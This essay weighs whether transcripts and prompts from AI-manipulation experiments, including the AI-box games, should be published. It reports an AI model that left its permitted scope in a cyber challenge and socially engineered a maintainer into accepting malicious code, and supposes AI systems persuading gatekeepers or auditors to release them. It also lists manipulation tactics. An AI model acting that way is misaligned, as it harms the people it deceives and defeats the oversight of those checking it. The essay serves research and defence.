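# Should demonstrations of successful AI manipulation be published or withheld?

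## What counts as a demonstration of AI manipulation, and what can be released

Researchers test whether AI systems can manipulate people. In a typical test, a paid volunteer talks with a chatbot that has been instructed to change the volunteer's mind or behaviour, and the researchers compare the volunteer's answers before and after. In some older tests, a person plays the part of the AI. Developers such as Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models, and university groups and governments run them too. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) counts dozens of studies of AI influence over two years, with more than 80,000 participants. When an attempt to influence a volunteer succeeds by illegitimate means, it counts as manipulation, and the test and its records together are a demonstration.

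Once testers have demonstrated manipulation, they have to decide what to make public. They can publish only the result, the whole conversation, or something in between. Publishing the conversation could warn people, help others build defences and let outsiders check the claim. It could also teach the trick to someone who wants to use it, or leave readers thinking that nobody sensible would have fallen for it.

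### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats manipulation as one of two forms of persuasion, so an AI can change someone's mind without manipulating them. Persuasion here means influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, because a threat of violence leaves no real choice. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief, but manipulation doesn't require lying. Someone who uses a friend's guilt to get a loan may say nothing untrue.

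*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme and distinguishes two kinds of harm. The process of manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because it tries to bypass the person's reasoning. The outcome may also be harmful, if the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest. A convincing demonstration therefore needs evidence of both the means the AI used and a change in the person's beliefs or behaviour.

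Most published experiments on "AI persuasion" only measure a person's attitude before and after a conversation, so they can show that it changed but not whether a good argument or a manipulative trick changed it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because a participant may have responded to honest arguments that appeared alongside manipulative ones. Reading the conversation does not always reveal which one did the persuading. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

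Researchers studying why AI is persuasive have mostly attributed it to the information the AI provides. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade and left it to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the ordinary persuasive version. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect either. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the AI's advantage over skilled people to the amount of information it can deliver. Transcripts of such conversations would mostly show an AI making arguments and supplying information to support them. But Scientific American, reporting on papers in *Nature* and *Science*,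 noted that chatbots shifted political attitudes even when their claims were wrong.

Some results are closer to manipulation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and there was no consistent evidence that arguing for the truth worked better. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against it. This suggests that people's own accounts of a conversation are a poor guide to whether the AI manipulated them, which matters when deciding what to release. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing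 the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced it.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an even cleaner test, in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, an effect that sound arguments are unlikely to have produced.

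### What testers can release

The table lists releases from smallest to largest. A system prompt, in the seventh row, is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. A trained persuader model is one that developers have trained further to persuade.

| Level of release | A reader can | A defender can | An attacker can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | learn that it happened, on trust | argue for resources, but build nothing | learn that trying is worthwhile |
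| Aggregate statistics | judge how large and how common the effect is | see which models, topics and audiences need attention | choose the stronger model or the easier topic |
| Method | judge whether the test was fair | repeat the test on another model | rehearse and measure their own attempts |
| List of tactics | put a name to a tactic when they meet it | teach people or software to flag it | turn the list into instructions |
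| Excerpts | see what a tactic sounds like | label examples for a detector | copy the wording |
| Full transcripts | follow the build-up and judge whether it was manipulation at all | study order and timing, and train detectors on whole conversations | imitate the sequence, or train a model on it |
| System prompts | see what the testers asked the AI to do | rerun the same attack against new safeguards | paste the prompt into any model that will accept it |
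| Trained persuader models | try a conversation for themselves | test defences against a live opponent | run the persuader on as many people as they can reach |

A single publication often covers several rows. Akbulut and colleagues released their testing protocols and materials, along with a list of eight manipulative cues with definitions and examples: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against an out-group, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Most of these would be familiar to anyone who has dealt with a pushy salesman, so an attacker would probably learn little from the names alone. The names are more useful to someone writing instructions for a detector.

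Publishing excerpts is a compromise, but it is riskier than it looks because the tester chooses them, and the natural choice is the moment when the person gave in. If the AI spent forty messages building trust, the message that finally worked will look weak on its own, and an outsider cannot tell from it whether the tester has described the rest of the conversation fairly.

Danger does not rise steadily down the table, because a transcript exposes far more about the participant than a prompt does, but a prompt is much easier to reuse. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) took the most effective persuasion prompt from earlier published work by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, gave it to another model, gpt-5.6-terra, and ran it on a UK sample of 1,500 in late July 2026. Telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent, the protective measure being tested, made it less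 persuasive. (This is in tension with the result on warnings in *Just the Facts*; perhaps people discount a political campaign's chatbot more readily than one that discusses conspiracy theories.) A campaign or a fraudster could have copied the same prompt with as little effort.

Releasing a model trained to persuade would give attackers the results of that training, which they could not get by copying text. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) describes a large UK study of 19 language models in which further training for persuasion increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model did.

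### Strong effects in the laboratory, weak ones outside

The stakes of these choices depend on how well AI persuasion works now, and in experiments it works well. Simon puts the average shift in the UK study at about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations averaging nine minutes were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same models, and 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained a month later. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

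AI can also change people's behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with those on behaviour, so a demonstration that an AI changed what people think is weak evidence that it can change what they do.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment, meaning that the plan of analysis was on record before the data came in. It assigned 3,160 participants at random to one of three groups:

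- One group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of it, without announcing that it was doing so.
- Another group had an ordinary chatbot for the same period.
- The remaining group had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

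Fading might explain some of the difference, since the covert arguments were spread over two months, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the rate *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports, roughly 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still about four times the covert effect. The experiment assigned people to groups at random, so the difference can't be explained by laboratory volunteers being unusually easy to sway. The covert chatbot also hid its purpose and had to wait for the subject to arise, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. The data barely support a guess, but the lack of opportunities seems the likelier explanation, given how little most people discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

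Political scientists hold that a message changes someone's mind only if the person receives it and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this account to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Researchers ordinarily pay people to take part in experiments, which guarantees that they receive the message, so the experiments measure whether they accept it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the effect on those who do. In one American campaign, 1.7 per cent of the voters who were sent text messages from a chatbot replied. If each of them had moved by the 10 points measured in the laboratory,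 the average voter on the list would have moved by 0.17 points.

Acceptance may also be lower outside the laboratory. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a misconception they held about economic policy. The warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent, and the people who received it argued back more. Laboratory participants seldom hear such warnings, but political opponents have good reason to issue them.

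The figure for text messages comes from *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) by the writer Karthik Tadepalli, who finds the gap reassuring. He points out that Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, and that polls in key races nevertheless underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He also notes that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached much of a real audience. The election evidence is thin, since advertisements are not conversations and polls miss for many reasons. Simon reaches a similar view by arguing that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Even so, he cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods.

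In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that ethical limits make experiments too gentle to show how persuasive AI can be. When OpenAI had contractors grade GPT-4o's arguments against those of users of a Reddit debating forum, its arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile while falsely posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The comparison is loose because the first study graded arguments and the second counted changed minds. But Linch writes that harmful persuasion in the real world "will almost certainly also be unethical and unfair". Linch still gives more weight to the lack of observed real-world effects than to the experiments.

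The AI Security Institute describes a model that, in the summer of 2026, went outside its permitted scope during a cyber security challenge and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the institute raises a slower danger. People in the institute's longer studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

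These positions conflict less than they seem to. The field experiment is good evidence about mass political persuasion through chatbots that people use for other things. It has little bearing on targets who are already listening, such as a maintainer who reads strangers' contributions, a lonely user, or an employee whose job is to question an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about this last case, since a system with the wrong objectives could try to persuade its own auditors. Many demonstrations of manipulation involve targets like these, and laboratory studies match those situations more closely than the field experiment does.

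### Four claims about publication

The dispute over release is about four expected effects of publication, one of which is on readers' confidence that they could resist manipulation. Opponents expect people who read a transcript already knowing how it ended to find the result obvious and the victim foolish, and to conclude that they would have resisted. Supporters expect readers who had doubted that manipulation was possible at all to become less confident.

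Whether readers become harder to manipulate is a separate question from how resistant they think they are. The hope that they do rests on inoculation, which means exposing people to a weakened and refuted form of an attack so that they recognise and resist the next one.

Attackers also read publications, and the concern with them is uplift, the extra success a publication gives them over what they could have managed without it. A working persuader model would presumably provide much more uplift than a list of old sales tricks.

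Defenders can use published examples to build detectors, train safer models and improve tests. But a defence may overfit to the published conversations and miss an attack in a different style.

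## The AI-box experiments and the original case for secrecy

In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, told a mailing list about an argument he expected its members to recognise. Someone would propose keeping an AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate with its programmers only by text, until it convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI much more intelligent than a person would talk its way out, and the other person would reply that they could always say no. He turned the disagreement into a bet in which he would play the AI in a private text chat and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper. Afterwards, they would reveal only who had won.

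### The rules and the results

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after the second game. Until then the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length. Under the written version:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for at least two hours, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The person playing the AI may lie, but may not offer bribes or make threats that reach outside the game.
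- Only a knowing and voluntary release counts, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words is no use.
- If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays them a sum fixed in advance.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both consent.

A gatekeeper can win under these rules by typing "no" for two hours. The imbalance is deliberate because the experiments were meant to settle a dispute, not to be a fair contest.

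Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002, against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake. He won again that July, against David McFadzean, for $20. He told the list that the second game lasted about four hours, since the AI may keep talking for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) reported three more games, which he had played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped playing, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

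Three wins out of five is remarkable in a game where one side can simply refuse, but five games are too few to estimate reliably how often such persuasion works. If they were a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The two losses are also hard to interpret. They came after the stakes had gone up, which might mean that people resist harder when more money is at stake, but the opponents had also changed. Yudkowsky thought the later ones were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could ever persuade them.

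### Why Yudkowsky withheld the conversations

When a member of the list asked to see the transcripts, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that keeping them secret was part of the point. He didn't want everyone reading them and saying that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought sceptics who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would have more trouble "logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". He also didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", the equivalent of the password that gives full control of a computer. This second concern, about attackers, could be right even if the one about readers is wrong.

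The argument about readers depends on their not knowing what was said. People who say that no words could persuade them have usually tried to imagine such words and failed. If they hear that someone equally sure gave in after a few hours, they learn that they could have missed something, but not what. If they read a transcript, they can answer the particular argument it contains. Once they have, they are again sure that no words could persuade them, perhaps a little more than before.

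This is a guess about psychology that research on overconfidence can test, and Yudkowsky had no data for it. The reactions to later games suggest that secrecy doesn't achieve its own aim very well. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described giving in to a flatmate called Ra after about four hours, having thought it impossible to lose to anyone short of a superintelligence. Datawitch published no transcript and did not say how Ra had done it, but several readers still said they could not imagine losing. One offered to play gatekeeper against anybody, betting at least $10,000 against the challenger's $1,000. People who post such offers are hardly typical readers, and nobody knows how many others became less confident. Still, withholding the conversation doesn't stop people from concluding that they would have resisted.

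### Beating the tactic and beating the tactician

A better version of the argument came out of a game that an internet user called Tuxedage won in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, the second time against SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as gatekeeper. In the discussion below the report, on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that when readers of a log see a tactic that would have failed on them, it "makes them think that they can defeat the tactician", even though the AI player might well have tried something else on them.

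This argument can hold even if readers judge the transcript correctly. Suppose a persuader has ten tactics, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of working on a given person, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the persuader wins about 65 per cent of the time. If a published transcript of one win shows only the tactic that succeeded, nine in ten readers will be right that it would have failed on them, even though nearly two thirds of all readers would have lost the game against all ten.

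The numbers are invented, but Tuxedage did prepare 30 to 40 approaches for the game against SoundLogic, choosing them after researching the opponent and expecting to have time for seven or eight at most. Eight tactics with a 10 per cent chance each would win 57 per cent of games. A persuader who could tell in advance which tactic suited which person would need only one attempt, and the transcript would then make the win look like the result of a single lucky argument.

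The assumption that tactics succeed or fail independently matters a great deal. Some people are probably hard to persuade with any tactic, in which case trying more tactics helps less. The table gives the persuader's chance of winning under three assumptions. In all three, any single tactic succeeds 10 per cent of the time across the population.

| Tactics tried | Each works independently on anyone | Half of people are immune, and each tactic works on the rest 20% of the time | One person in ten falls for everything, and the others for nothing |
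|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 10% |

The argument fails in the right-hand column, because a reader who can resist the published tactic can resist them all. The real situation is presumably somewhere to the left of that column. SoundLogic's earlier victories suggest that some people are generally harder to persuade, and the eventual loss suggests that they aren't immune. Tactics can also reinforce one another, which would raise the chances, and Tuxedage chose them with this in mind.

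I would not take 65 per cent as an estimate of anything, though.

The 65 per cent figure is only a result of the assumptions, and Tuxedage's own advice is that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly. The argument still holds with much smaller numbers. If each tactic works 1 per cent of the time, a persuader who tries eight of them wins about 8 per cent of games, even though 99 readers in 100 would be right to say that any given tactic wouldn't work on them.

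One participant in the same discussion replied, persuasively, that readers need only believe that some gatekeeper would give in, even if they think they wouldn't themselves. A convincing transcript is excellent evidence of that. People already accept that power corrupts without thinking that it would corrupt them. More transcripts, and more varied ones, would make it look worse to rely on gatekeepers at all.

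The arithmetic supports this commenter. If ten transcripts came out, each showing a different one of the ten tactics, readers would be vulnerable to one of them on average, and 65 per cent would be vulnerable to at least one, though they might not recognise which. Even so, the tactic-and-tactician argument is a strong reason not to publish a single transcript on its own, but a much weaker reason not to publish a varied collection.

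### What a secret result can prove

Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that nothing anyone could say would persuade a determined gatekeeper. One genuine counterexample is enough to do that, even without a published transcript, but secrecy makes it harder for others to check that the counterexample is genuine.

Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, immediately objected that the person playing the AI might lie, starting with the promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, and that the AI wins only once the gatekeeper sends a message saying so. The AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky added that "if you can get consent, that shows something in itself".

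A signed message of this kind rules out a false claim by the AI player alone, but the two players could still have colluded. Ron Garret, commenting on *Shut up and do the impossible!*, said that in Yudkowsky's place he would have sent the gatekeeper $500 and promised another $500 for announcing a loss, and that this was by far the most likely explanation of the wins. Others suspected that a gatekeeper who cared about AI safety might have agreed to lose because a public loss would make people take the danger seriously. Commenters disagreed about whether the rules allowed an AI player to suggest this, and without a log nobody could tell how the players had understood the rules.

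Russell Wallace, who had kept Yudkowsky in the box in one of the later games, said there were no cheap tricks and that both players followed the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. This is some evidence of fair play, since Wallace had no defeat to excuse, but Wallace could vouch only for a game that the AI lost. Garret asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky hadn't invented Wallace.

Garret's reasoning is sound given his starting assumptions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a person could win such a game honestly, and a 2 per cent chance that, without an honest win, the players would announce a staged one. By the ordinary rules of probability, an announced win should raise this reader's belief in an honest win to about 34 per cent, so fraud would still be the likelier explanation. A reader who started at 20 per cent should end at about 93 per cent. The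 bare outcome is therefore most convincing to people who already found an honest win plausible, and least convincing to the sceptics whom Yudkowsky wanted to reach. Some of the forum users he quotes did wonder whether he had faked the tests.

A reported result is much more credible if somebody else has read the log. Tuxedage gave the log of the SoundLogic game to the gatekeeper from an earlier game, who confirmed the outcome and found no breach of the rules. If such a check cut the chance of an undetected fake from 2 per cent to 0.2, the sceptical reader above should end up about 83 per cent confident instead of 34. This assumes that the sceptic trusts the person who read the log, and Tuxedage called this one only "sorta independent". In the discussion of Datawitch's game, a commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether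 the AI player offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI safety. The answers would address the main suspicions and reveal almost nothing else.

Hal Finney instead questioned how determined the gatekeepers had been in the first place. They said they were firmly committed, but he wondered what they imagined would happen if they let the AI out. Finney (2002) suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for holding out, and that the players publish this conversation. Readers could then see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was before the game began. The proposal has little downside because it reveals nothing about the manipulation itself. Yudkowsky promised to suggest it next time, and his rules page recommends it.

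None of these measures shows that the result would carry over to a real AI. The gatekeeper knows that nothing terrible will happen if they lose a game, and a person guarding something dangerous might be far more stubborn. Datawitch replied that the game is also easier than the real job, because it lasts a few hours rather than a whole career, the AI can't escape in any other way, and the opponent is only human. Both points are fair, and there is no obvious way to tell which matters more.

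### The weakness that nobody learns about

Even when an outcome is perfectly verified, people still don't know what went wrong. A later commenter on *Shut up and do the impossible!* raised two possibilities, and the case for secrecy looks weak under both. If the wins exploited one particular weakness, the people who will have to guard real systems need to know about it. If people have many weaknesses, the persuader can reveal one and use another next time.

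The tactic-and-tactician argument is a reply to the second half of this. Giving away one weakness out of many may cost the persuader little, but it could still leave readers feeling safer than they are. An earlier exchange on the same page went over this ground. Someone preparing to play the AI had thought of an approach that would stop working once it was explained. In that case, came the answer, explaining it to every AI researcher would immunise them. Another commenter agreed, unless it also made them overestimate their protection against everything that they hadn't yet heard of. (The person with the approach played the game and lost.)

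The first half is harder to answer. When asked, Datawitch agreed that the flaw Ra had exploited was universal or at least common, and expected to give in faster if Ra used the same technique again. If the flaw is that common, the arithmetic of the previous pages doesn't apply to this game. Many readers who said the tactic would fail on them would be wrong, and anyone relying on human gatekeepers would have good reason to want the details. But Datawitch, the one person who had been through it, did not expect knowing the trick to help. These are one losing player's opinions, given shortly after an exhausting evening, so they are weak evidence.

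SoundLogic's estimates before and after losing to Tuxedage suggest that playing the game taught more than hearing about it. SoundLogic at first gave Tuxedage a 1 per cent chance of winning, and raised it to 10 per cent after hearing anecdotes about earlier games. Before playing, SoundLogic also estimated a 30 per cent chance of personally losing to a real AI, and a 70 per cent chance that the average person would lose. After the game, SoundLogic put both chances at 99 to 100 per cent, and so no longer expected to do better than the average person. The dispute is about whether the effect of reading a full transcript would be closer to that of hearing anecdotes or that of losing, and nobody asked a reader the same questions.

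### Which logs become public

Many people besides Yudkowsky have played the game. The AI Alignment Forum lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached the participants himself and set no time limit. Some players have published their logs. A participant in the discussion of Tuxedage's games recalled seeing at least four or five such logs and said the gatekeeper had won in all of them.

This is what one would expect even if AI players won fairly often, because both players are more likely to agree to publish when the manipulation has failed. A gatekeeper who held out has something to boast about and no method to protect beyond refusing repeatedly, while one who gave in may be embarrassed, and the winning AI player may want to use the same approach again. The original rule of secrecy applies whoever wins, so it would not distort the record if everyone followed it, but the exception for mutual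 consent skews the record toward failed manipulations.

Tuxedage was so reluctant to release the winning log that paying him to play another game, at $300 plus $450 for a win, would probably have cost less than buying the log. One reader suspected that he was really embarrassed by how weak the arguments would look. That could be true, but it would not settle whether to publish the log, since defenders of secrecy expect even arguments that worked to look weak afterwards. Another reader asked him to publish only the tenth-best argument and those below it. Tuxedage answered that many of the less effective ones were already public. This compromise would make the record more misleading, because people would judge the danger by the arguments least likely to work.

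Announcements of results may be biased in the opposite direction. A gatekeeper's surprising defeat makes a good story, while a gatekeeper who wins as expected may not bother to write it up. One commenter on Datawitch's report had won without writing it up, and wondered how many others had done the same. Suppose that people play 100 games and the AI wins ten. The players announce all ten of the AI's wins but only 20 of its 90 losses, and they release five logs, all from games that the gatekeeper won. Although the AI won 10% of the games, someone who counts the announcements will think it wins a third of the time, and someone who reads only the logs will think it never wins.

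Registering each game in public before it starts would expose the missing results. Datawitch mentions that players are supposed to do this, and that the two of them didn't. Agreeing beforehand to publish the log whatever happens would deal with the missing transcripts but change the game. Datawitch had told Ra things that were not for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if they hadn't expected privacy. A gatekeeper who knows the log will be published also has a strong reason not to be seen letting the AI out. Players could avoid both problems by agreeing before the game that an outsider will read the log, whoever wins, and report on it without publishing it.

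## Whether readers conclude that they would have resisted

Yudkowsky kept his conversations secret because he expected readers to say that the same words wouldn't have worked on them. Psychologists have separately studied four things that could make readers of a published transcript too sure they would have resisted. Readers already know how the conversation ended, the publisher has usually told them which messages were manipulative, they read calmly, and they compare themselves with the person who gave in. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others, and a few findings suggest that readers might become less confident instead.

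### Knowing how it ended

Knowing the outcome exposes readers to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, described the experiments that began research on this bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the account plus a sentence stating the outcome. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the account.

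Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two psychotherapy patients, which gave 24 comparisons. Announcing an ending raised its estimated probability in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for a British victory, which students rated at 57 per cent if they thought it had happened and at 34 per cent if they had heard no ending. The announcement also changed which details seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A reader of a transcript probably does something similar with a gatekeeper's passing remark about being tired, which looks important only if the gatekeeper later gives in.

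Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students learned the ending but had to answer as if they hadn't, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students guessed the answers of others who did not know the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points higher when they knew it themselves. The third result is the most relevant to transcripts, because it suggests that readers will think the victim could see what they themselves can see only afterwards. Fischhoff wrote that a decision-maker's misfortune then looks like "incompetence, folly, or worse".

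Hindsight bias isn't large enough to make a surprising defeat look obvious. Fischhoff calculated that announcing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. A reader who would have given the gatekeeper's defeat a 10 per cent chance would then give it about 18 per cent. With the strongest effect in any of the 24 comparisons, the same reader would give it 28 per cent.

Later research points to a modest effect too. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who knew the outcome would give a higher estimate than one who didn't about 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with no bias. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories, which transcripts resemble, than for almanac questions. An earlier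 analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures that may be the same study. Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted by the psychologist Rubin, concluded after their own null result that researchers had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

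Hindsight bias also does not always make readers overconfident. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), distinguishes the belief that an event had to happen from the belief that one would have known it would happen. A reader with only the first belief thinks the gatekeeper could not have resisted, which is a reason to worry more about AI persuasion. Only the second belief makes readers overconfident, and Fischhoff's first experiment mostly measured the first.

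Roese and Vohs do give reasons to expect the second. Bystanders to a defeat, such as sports fans, tend to claim they knew it was coming, whereas people who were in control say nobody could have known. In one study of how people judged a rape, those with more hindsight bias also blamed the victim more, and the bias led people to believe that something deep in the victim's character had caused it.

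The best support for secrecy is Roese and Vohs's finding that a surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Someone who hears only that the AI won has no such explanation. A transcript provides one, and a better story produces a stronger bias. If this carries over to AI manipulation, a short excerpt that ends with the person giving in should produce more hindsight bias than the long, untidy log it came from.

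Expertise doesn't reliably protect readers from the bias, but publishers could try to counteract it. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things might have turned out differently. This reduced the bias, but didn't eliminate it, in physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis after learning the correct one. Two or three alternatives are enough, and people who struggle to think of ten may decide that the alternatives were far-fetched. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Perhaps one technique works, but averaging it with several that don't obscures its effect.

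It may also help to show what the other person was paying attention to. In experiments with blurred photographs, people who had seen the sharp version overestimated how many others would recognise the blurred one, and seeing where those others had looked reduced the error. The equivalent for a transcript would be the gatekeeper's notes on what they were thinking at each point. A publisher could also stop the transcript before the end and ask readers to predict the result, which would put them in the position of Fischhoff's uninformed group.

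### Having the trick pointed out

People have to notice manipulation before they can object to it, and most don't notice it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot whose messages contained planted tricks, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. Participants flagged flattery and excessive agreement 4 per cent of the time and followed the accompanying advice 77 per cent of the time.

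In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled and explained the AI's tactics as they appeared and disclosed its possible objective. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's objective than those of people without the interface.

Anyone who reads an annotated transcript has the same advantages as the people who had the interface, and the victim had none of them. A reader who says "I would have resisted that" might have resisted only with the labels. This mistake could matter much more than hindsight bias, given how much the labels helped, although neither team asked anyone to read another person's conversation.

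Even a reader who would have spotted the trick can't conclude that they would have resisted it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping but still often chose the product it promoted. In their own study, participants who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more of the tricks but followed the AI's advice as often as other participants. Brief warnings at the right moment cut compliance from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent without making people flag more messages. Spotting manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate skills, and reading a transcript only exercises the skill of spotting it.

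Sometimes readers are right to think they would have resisted. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their manipulative AI on 12 volunteers, it was often so blatant that people saw through it without help, and the researchers had to make it subtler for the main study. Readers will feel justified contempt for a publisher who releases a crude attempt.

People may not notice at all when a chatbot influences their moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency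 when a participant's rating was above five and for strictness when it was below.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, as it did with 26 of the participants who completed the study, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the control cases did not change significantly. But participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants largely did not notice the attempt to influence them.

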